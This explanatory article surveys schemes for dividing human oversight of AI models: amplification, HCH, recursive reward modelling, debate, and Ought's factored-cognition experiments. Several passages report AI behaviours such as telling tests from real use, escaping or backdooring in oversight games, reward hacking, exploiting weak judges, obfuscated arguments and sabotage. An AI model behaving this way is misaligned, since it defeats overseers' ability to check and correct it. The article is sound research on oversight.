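# Dividing human oversight of a large AI model among specialist reviewers

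## Why oversight is divided, and what can be divided

Oversight of an AI model means checking what the model does, or how it does it, so that people can find and correct errors and harmful behaviour. In divided oversight, each reviewer judges only part of the model's work, or part of the model itself, and an agreed procedure combines the judgements into a single verdict. AI safety researchers have proposed several such schemes, mostly because they expect models to produce work that no one person can check. Medicine already judges clinical trials in a similar way, so a trial is a convenient example.

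Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text such as answers, reports or computer code. Each is built on a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes such a network as layers of small processing units called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting them when the network makes mistakes, such as predicting the wrong next word. A later stage of training rewards outputs that people prefer. Developers can then connect the model to a web browser or a programming environment and let it carry out a task over many steps. People call a model used this way an agent.

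An overseer needs to check how the model reached an output as well as whether the output is correct. The model may have done something harmful along the way, or used a method that will fail on later cases. Reviewers' mistakes also affect later outputs, because developers use human judgements to train the model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that this training carries errors of judgement into the model and can reward work that only looks good.

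### Three limits on a single reviewer

The plainest limit on oversight is the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reads before it is merged. In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, AI was writing about 90% of them, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The company's total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

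The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. AI review bots filled the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

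He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but this is a crude measure that misses unnoticed defects and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and the tools were not assigned at random. The case is better evidence about reviewers than about code. The reviewers were human specialists working in their own field on their own company's software, and when the work doubled, they still wrote the same amount of criticism per month.

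Other companies rely on human checking just as heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The same survey describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. It is also hard to tell in advance how much checking a system needs. In another comparison, two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. Most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee systems in real settings.

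Hiring more reviewers would fix the volume problem if they could judge the work, but the work can require more expertise than one person has. Leading models pass licensing exams in both law and medicine, which very few people could do. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* starts from the observation that even the best experts know a single narrow area, so none of them can confirm the answer to a task that draws on several. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart problem but not identify what the problem is.

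The remaining limit is that even an expert who reads a model's output cannot see the process that produced it. That process involves billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and the network spreads what it represents across many neurons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, and the methods they use to try require major simplifying assumptions. People disagree about how much of a network humans can understand, but nobody proposes that one person read all of it.

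### Split, assign, judge, combine

Schemes for dividing oversight differ a great deal in detail and share the same four steps.

1. Split. A person, a model or a standing checklist cuts the thing under review into pieces.
2. Assign. Each piece goes to a reviewer, along with as much or as little of the surrounding material as the scheme allows. The reviewer may be a specialist (someone competent on one kind of piece and not on the whole), a lay person or another AI model.
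3. Judge. The reviewer returns a verdict on the piece. It can be a yes or no, a grade, or just a statement that something is wrong.
4. Combine. A combination rule turns the verdicts into a judgement on the whole. The rule may be mechanical, such as "one failure sinks everything", or it may be a person who reads all the verdicts and decides.

It is easy to underestimate how much the way the work is divided matters. If a flaw falls between two pieces, no reviewer is responsible for it, and reviewing each piece carefully will not find it.

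At least four things can be divided among reviewers: the question, the list of criteria, the fields of expertise, and the network. To see how these differ, suppose a model has read the report of a clinical trial of a new heart drug and written a long assessment concluding that doctors can trust the result. Somebody has to check that assessment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, built a model of this kind to assess whether flaws in the way researchers ran a trial might have distorted its result. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tried four general-purpose models on the same task, which they describe as time-consuming and inconsistent even among experts.

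One way to divide oversight is to split a question into smaller ones. "Can doctors trust this result?" becomes "Did chance alone decide which patients got the drug?", "Did too many patients drop out?" and so on. Each of those is split further, until a reviewer gets a question as small as "Could the doctor enrolling a patient have known which treatment came next?" The answers to the smaller questions are then used to answer the larger ones. Amplification, a proposal to build a more capable overseer by letting a person delegate subquestions to many assistants, uses a similar approach.

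Splitting by criterion starts from a list that someone drew up beforehand and that stays the same for every trial. Medicine has a well-known list of this kind, the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, or RoB 2. It covers five domains:

- the randomisation of patients
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing outcome data
- the measurement of the outcome
- the selection of which results to report

*Enhancement of Vascularization and Ovarian Follicle Survival Using Stem Cells*, a review that used RoB 2, explains that a reviewer answers "signaling questions" in each domain with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm uses those answers to propose a grade for the domain, and the overall grade is based on the domain grades. RoB 2 divides the judgement into domains but does not assign them to different reviewers. In *Effectiveness of Virtual Reality–Based Early Rehabilitation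 Strategies*, another review that used it, two people independently assessed every study. Fully divided oversight would give randomisation to one reviewer and missing data to another, and neither would need to grade the rest of the trial.

Oversight can be divided by field, according to what the reviewers know. A cardiologist checks whether a drug trial measured an outcome that matters to heart patients, a statistician checks how the model handled the missing data, and a pharmacologist checks the dose. They can all read the same document, but each judges only the part in their own field and may be able to say only that the model got that part wrong.

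The split by component divides up the model that wrote the assessment, rather than the assessment's text. A component can be a neuron, a circuit of connected neurons, or a feature, which is a pattern the network has learned to represent. A reviewer might get one component that becomes active whenever a trial report mentions patients dropping out, and have to say what it does and whether it looks harmless. *Reverse engineering using interpretability*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests also writing a description of each component, training a small model to imitate a person computing what the description specifies, and assembling the imitations into a new network. Every part of the new network would then do what people believe it does.

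### Bottom-up monitoring and its neighbours

Bottom-up monitoring means judging a system's pieces first and then combining the results. Top-down monitoring starts with the system's overall behaviour and looks at pieces only where something seems wrong. To monitor the trial-assessing model from the top down, a hospital would give it a few hundred trials with known flaws, compare its conclusions with the right ones, and investigate its errors.

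Top-down monitoring usually takes fewer resources, and it observes what people care about directly, but it misses behaviour that the tests do not bring out. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will probably not turn up in a few hundred trials. Tests can also mislead when a model can distinguish them from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes has become more common. The main attraction of working from the bottom up, at least where each piece is a component, is that a reviewer who examined the right component might find a fault before it had ever appeared in the model's behaviour. Splitting a finished assessment into criteria gives no such early warning, because the reviewers are still looking at outputs.

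Divided oversight also differs from asking several people to judge the same whole, as a jury or a panel of peer reviewers does. Everyone on such a panel has the full document, and the hope is that one person will catch what another missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 45 expert scientists to assess reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The points raised by two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped only 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for AI reviewers. So human reviewers spread out over a paper to some extent without being told to, although nobody has made sure that they cover all of it. A panel of AI models spreads out less, and if its members also share an error, adding more of them will not remove it.

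Oversight can also be divided the way organisations ordinarily divide labour. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they expect several people to share the work. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how operators and developers communicate. In their hospital example, where an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for gradual changes in the tool. Both know what the tool is for, and the radiologist can contact the safety officer about anything odd that falls under the officer's responsibilities. In stricter schemes of divided oversight, a reviewer may have only one subquestion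 or one neuron, without knowing what it contributes to or having anyone to contact about it.

### Two questions for every scheme

Can a reviewer judge one piece without the rest? The record of RoB 2 gives reason for doubt. Its users have the whole trial report and a carefully written list of questions, yet experienced reviewers agreed little in a study by Minozzi and colleagues, cited in Sahu (2026), *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*. The study measured agreement using kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.16 overall and ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 in single domains. Dividing a judgement evidently does not make the smaller judgements easy, even for human specialists who can look up anything they like.

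Correct judgements on the parts do not always settle the judgement on the whole. *Effectiveness of Virtual Reality–Based Early Rehabilitation Strategies* sets out the rule RoB 2 uses to combine its grades for five domains. A trial is at low risk of bias if all five domains are low, and at high risk if any domain is high. Someone could apply that part of the rule without opening the trial report. "Some concerns" in one domain gives "some concerns" overall, but "some concerns" in multiple domains can make the overall risk high, and a reviewer has to decide when it does. That decision depends partly on whether the concerns are about the same patients, which the separate grades do not record.

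The difficulty is sharper for neural networks. A 2026 post from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, considers a deliberately bad plan, which is to check a model's neurons one at a time and conclude that the model is not deceptive because no single neuron can be. The plan fails because deception, like the rest of a model's thinking, lies in how the components interact. The post therefore argues for a much stronger requirement, that the pieces be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes training a model to break complex tasks into subtasks that people can still guide. It calls the optimistic assumption that aligned parts produce an aligned whole "part-to-complete generalization", and treats it as a hypothesis.

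It is hard to divide oversight so that reviewers can both describe each piece accurately and tell whether the combination is dangerous. In *reverse engineering using interpretability*, the difficulty is choosing the size of the pieces. A reviewer can perfectly describe a piece as small as "this part outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1" and learn nothing about whether the model seeks power. With a few large pieces, people could easily see whether the combination was dangerous, but they would struggle to say accurately what each piece does.

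## Dividing by question: amplification and trees of delegated questions

Repeatedly splitting a question into smaller ones produces a tree, with the original question at the top and, at the bottom, questions small enough for someone to answer directly. Researchers have used such trees to define what counts as a good answer to a hard question and to train models to give one.

### Humans consulting HCH

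*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a LessWrong post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, presents the purest version as a thought experiment. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", so the name, like the definition, refers to itself.

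*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The designs might be a tram line and a network of express buses. Hugh, at the top, asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of Hugh receives the cost question and splits it into four, about construction, running costs, disruption to the city, and how much weight to give costs decades from now. Four more copies answer these. The one with the construction question looks up what similar projects cost and adjusts for the differences.

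The copies then pass their answers back up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the four copies report that the tram costs 600 million more to build, that the buses cost 20 million a year more to run for thirty years, that the disruption is about equal, and that the right discount rate for future costs is 4% a year. The two designs cost the same before discounting, but at 4% the thirty years of extra running costs are worth only about 350 million today, so the buses are cheaper by about 250 million. The copy with the cost question tells Hugh that the buses cost less, and Hugh weighs that against the answers on usefulness and risk. Hugh does not learn that the result depended on the discount rate unless the copy mentions it or Hugh asks.

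Even a shallow tree contains a lot of work. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a research project on this kind of delegation, starts with one person who has 15 minutes, a computer and 100 assistants, each a fast copy of that person who also has 15 minutes. If each assistant has another 100, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a year of full-time work. One more layer brings the total to over a million people.

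Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems. One, which the commenter cousin_it raised under the post, is that many different machines probably satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For instance, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine answers, every possible answer fits the definition. A tree with a fixed number of layers avoids this, because the copies at the bottom have nobody to consult.

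Nobody can build HCH, but a prediction algorithm could replace the machine by predicting what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a system could not be more capable than the algorithm, and paulfchristiano did not know whether it would be as capable. The post also describes a trade-off in which a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

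### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a way of training a model to stand in for the copies. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question, and the system records every decision that H made.
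2. A second model, H′, learns from the records to imitate the way H asks subquestions and combines the answers.
3. H′ and the copies of X answer a much larger supply of questions together, which takes no human time.
4. X learns to give in one step the answers that the team reached in many.

At first X answers at random, so it gives H no useful help, but H can still answer some questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X has learned, and X learns those answers too. The team of H and X always answers slightly better than X alone, so it can oversee X. If all goes well, X comes to approximate the answers of an enormous tree of copies of H.

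The scheme needs no outside measure of a good answer. In the transport example, H decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, and X is supposed to learn that value judgement along with the facts. This is the scheme's main attraction for safety. The alternative is often a measurable proxy, such as reported passenger satisfaction, and a capable model may learn to raise the proxy without improving the transport.

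The tree exists only during training. The finished model answers in one step and may use a completely different method from H's, perhaps one that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient. But it also means that a person's approval of every step in the tree does not cover the steps the finished model takes.

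### Recursive reward modelling

In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues built it, the model copies the team's answers. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed using assistants to judge answers instead. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate an output. Developers then train an agent to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reward modeling fails when people cannot rate the outputs.

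Recursive reward modelling is meant to get around this. Developers first train an agent on work that people can rate unaided. That agent helps people rate the work of a second, more capable agent, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and assess each novel, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each task is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by rating their work in the ordinary way.

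The approach assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. It also needs the list of jobs to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, the agent earns no reward for originality and may sacrifice it for something that is rewarded. One proposed remedy is to have one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects the first left out.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether small errors in one agent grow larger in the next. If people can keep the errors within bounds, they can argue, as in a proof by induction, that the whole series is safe because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps people train another aligned agent.

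### Debate

A person cannot read a tree with ten thousand branches. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models argue over the answer until they reach a point that a person can judge. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

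A full comparison would include the beaches in Bali and the summer weather in Alaska, but the debaters never discuss them because a debate follows only one branch of the tree. The judge can still infer something about the other branches, because each debater wants to win and chooses its strongest point. If a better objection to Bali existed, the first debater would have used it. This reasoning works only if both debaters are strong and if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to settle.

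Counting the primes below a million is a cleaner example. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose a model claims it is 78,500. The judge can add and can test whether a number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million numbers. The judge makes the model give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong, and the opposing model points to it. The first model must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the two models disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it. The judge can therefore catch the false total by following one path through a tree with a million endpoints.

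Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. It can also check a model's proposed solutions to any problem in the larger class NP. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A tree of delegated questions with a polynomial number of layers reaches the same class, so in theory amplification and debate are about equally powerful.

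The honest debater in this theory might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original version could not.

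Debate and amplification differ most in who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates a person has to think of them. In debate, an opponent looks for the weak point in an argument, so debate could still work where no human would know what to ask. But debate may do worse on conclusions that depend on many pieces of weak evidence together. A debater can summarize that evidence and let the opponent attack any part of it, but Irving and colleagues were not sure that this gives the right result when the evidence does not combine as simply as adding up primes.

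They also ran a small test with an AI judge that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false answer first, it was right 88.9% of the time.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small, self-contained piece. Ought describes the contributions as "mostly context-free" and the workers as people "who don't know the big picture". Training a model this way requires four assumptions to be true, and some are better supported than others.

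Delegation requires that hard questions can be split into self-contained parts. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often do things that no member could do alone. But members of an organisation talk to each other and learn what the others are working on, so this is better evidence for dividing work than for dividing it among people who see only their own piece. Whether a question can be split this way probably depends on the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods of having language models split up tasks and found that the best method depended on the task. Splitting into parallel parts suited writing and reading comprehension, but the best results on computer code came from ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

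A person must also be able to do each part with only the material that comes with it. Logic gives some reason for optimism, because a reader can check that "left adjoints are unique" and "the free functor is a left adjoint" together imply "the free functor is unique" without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues use a similar example, about a proof thousands of pages long, and expect it to leave readers uneasy because someone who doesn't understand the words might miss a hidden flaw. It is also unclear how someone with 15 minutes could do a part that takes years of practice, such as reading a brain scan.

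Someone then has to combine the answers. The team only has to do better than one copy of the model. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies together perform 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another if the task does not allow them to work in parallel, and they avoid the office politics of human teams. But if a question needs 100 subanswers to all be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, all of them will be right only 37% of the time.

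Lastly, training has to preserve what the team achieved. The model imitates the team and tends to be slightly less accurate, and its mistakes feed into the team's next round of answers. The training questions must also include the kinds of subquestions the team will ask, or the model will face questions unlike any it has trained on. Researchers could test training first because they could do so without human judges.

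### Two training experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to give an item's position after as many as 63 shuffles. A question about 12 shuffles splits into two easier ones, which ask where the item is after six shuffles and where an item starting from there ends up after six more. Further splitting leads to questions about a single shuffle, which the system answers by looking up the rule. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out a variable's value from a long chain of definitions.

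The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task. So the model could learn a complicated skill from a fairly small number of examples of a much simpler one, and its errors did not grow uncontrollably as the questions became harder.

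A short program written by the researchers played the role of H in place of a human, and it always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues state that their results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions. The experiment supports the claim about training but gives no evidence for or against the other three claims.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A person took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, so a program cut each book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book.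 At each level, it was also given summaries of what came earlier in the story for context.

The judges were lay people, paid by the hour and trained for the task. They wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model, which was trained on their examples and choices. At the bottom of the tree, reading a passage took about two and a half minutes and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. At higher levels the judges read summaries instead of the original text. They could therefore supervise the summary of a whole novel without reading it, and each judgement took less than a fiftieth of the time it would have taken if they had read the book.

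Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it could not have seen. They paid two people to read each book and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Some human-written summaries also got these scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The model confused characters and often missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that Obama had been president. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because they contained the errors of every level below.

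Some of the errors came directly from dividing the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge further up the tree would have had no reason to object, because judges were told to compare each summary with the text immediately below it, not with the book. Wu and colleagues thought that letting judges consult the book might have reduced this problem, but the models of the time could not process enough text.

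Other failures would be harder to fix. A growing resentment between two characters may be one of the book's main themes but show only in small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A detail in a mystery may not matter until 300 pages later. Even if every judge in the tree did the job perfectly, the summaries would still leave out these things.

Training on the upper levels did not help either. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels, and the last model to train on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this. They suggested, among other things, that poor lower-level summaries made the level above harder for people to judge, since judges agreed with each other less when the material they received was less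 coherent. One clear benefit of the tree for oversight was that someone who doubted a fact in the final summary could trace it down to the original passage.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly tested one round of delegation or one short debate rather than a deep tree. In the study of human and AI judgement by Shi and colleagues, a model split a safety-related task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. Groups of three online workers, answering by majority vote, were right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it.

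On questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, however, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. For oversight, this drop matters more than the small overall gain. The comparison between the two conditions was not controlled, and on one set of questions the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. At the least, splitting up a task does not protect people from a model's mistakes if the same model splits the task and answers most of the subtasks.

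In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied longer chains, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They had AI models of different abilities play four games between an overseer and an opponent. The overseer had to identify a liar in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a backdoor hidden in code, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. They measured how skill at each game rose with general ability and estimated the chance that oversight would succeed at every step of a chain.

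The researchers expressed the gap in ability using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. With 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, the whole chain succeeded 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario. The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges of debates, while more capable debaters were not much better at fooling judges. The percentages are rough because the calculation treats the links in the chain as independent and the researchers had simply instructed the opponents to deceive.

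*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge that is weaker than the debaters. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only from the proposer. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

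Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so almost all of the benefit came from one independent criticism. In theory, however, debate gets its power from narrowing a dispute over many rounds, as in the example of the primes. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals would help if developers used debate to train a model.

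Debate sometimes helps human judges correct mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people with no expertise in the scientific and technological developments under discussion, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than four in ten people still chose the wrong statement after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not meaningfully change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

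Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers told each debater which side to defend, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' work was free to agree with the proposer. The questions were also about facts rather than code or puzzles, so judges had less they could check for themselves.

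Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models, not only to test judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence in 2026 that such training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. They also cite Wells and colleagues, who found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

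*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a company would have to establish before it could rely on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debate, being good at debate must mean that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest once it is in use, and the setting must tolerate a few errors. The experiments on judges mainly concern the second condition and only partly support it. That condition would also fail if a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that the honest debater cannot find the faulty step despite knowing the argument is wrong.

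## Experiments in which each person saw only one piece

In the training experiments, a program split up the problems, so the results did not show whether people can split up hard problems themselves. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tried to find out between 2018 and 2020 by testing the factored cognition hypothesis, on which amplification depends. People did all the work in these experiments, including the parts that AI models would eventually take over.

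Ought (2018) began with Mosaic, a web app in which a user could ask a question, break it into subquestions and build a tree of answers. By July 2018 people had tried it only informally and one at a time. This was a weak test of whether people can work while seeing only one piece, because someone who writes every question in a tree also remembers the other branches.

Later that year Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations working in Mosaic at once. In all but one session they answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

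The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, because this keeps the pieces small without rushing anyone. It concluded that the whole idea seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The staff were confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably this way, but doubted that such questions tested the hard part of the problem.

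### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought also ran a looser experiment called Relay, in which 103 programmers volunteered to solve puzzles from the website Project Euler. These puzzles require mathematical insight and a working program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player then took over both for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer.

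The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. This result is better than it sounds, because many of the unsolved problems received less work than a single person might have needed. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and the 40 problems received an average of 72 minutes each. That time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems never had a chain of more than five people.

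The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress. Their program kept a record of which digits each number contained, but one line wrongly marked the number's first digit as missing. Every later player could see that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size well enough to find the error, and it was still there when the last player finished.

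Other chains went better. Three players solved a problem called Prize Strings by building quickly on one another's work. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

Players' progress depended heavily on the state of the notes. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a small, self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, for instance, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. Finding a bug, however, usually requires understanding both the problem and the code. This makes oversight hard to divide,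 since a reviewer's job is mostly to find faults.

Ought listed three habits that seemed to help: spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready. It did not think it had learned anything substantial about which ways of splitting up a problem work best.

Ought also did not conclude that relays are a bad way to solve problems, although it thought that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay than alone. It had not rigorously compared relays with people working alone. The players had little practice, and most needed several attempts to learn that leaving the work in good order for the next person mattered more than making as much progress as possible. Their skill varied so much that some could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so it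 is hard to tell whether the relay caused a failure. Most were also strangers to one another and could not know whether to trust the code they inherited.

Another reason not to rely on Relay is that every player could look at the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, and lacked only the time to take it in. The factored cognition hypothesis is about people who have enough time for their piece but cannot see the rest.

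### From splitting the work to splitting its evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers piece by piece, which it called factored generation, to having them evaluate finished answers piece by piece, which it called factored evaluation. In a simple example, a participant in factored generation lists the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation chooses the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat".

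Ought gave several reasons for the change in an October 2019 update. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, and somebody can tell which answers are good, there is no point in reproducing those answers from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Any interesting task also needed an enormous tree. Ought had tried to shrink the trees by letting well-informed participants, whom it called oracles, answer the easy branches directly so that everyone else could work on the hard ones. Once an adversary was choosing which branches were hard, the exercise was already close to evaluation.

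The last reason concerned training. A model can be trained to imitate a record of people splitting up a task, but if it can't imitate it perfectly, it also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts is better. A judge gives this feedback by choosing between two answers.

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so never saw the whole text. Two experts had read all of it, and each proposed an answer. The honest expert tried to help the judge, while the malicious expert tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. Neither could misquote the text or lie about where a quotation came from.

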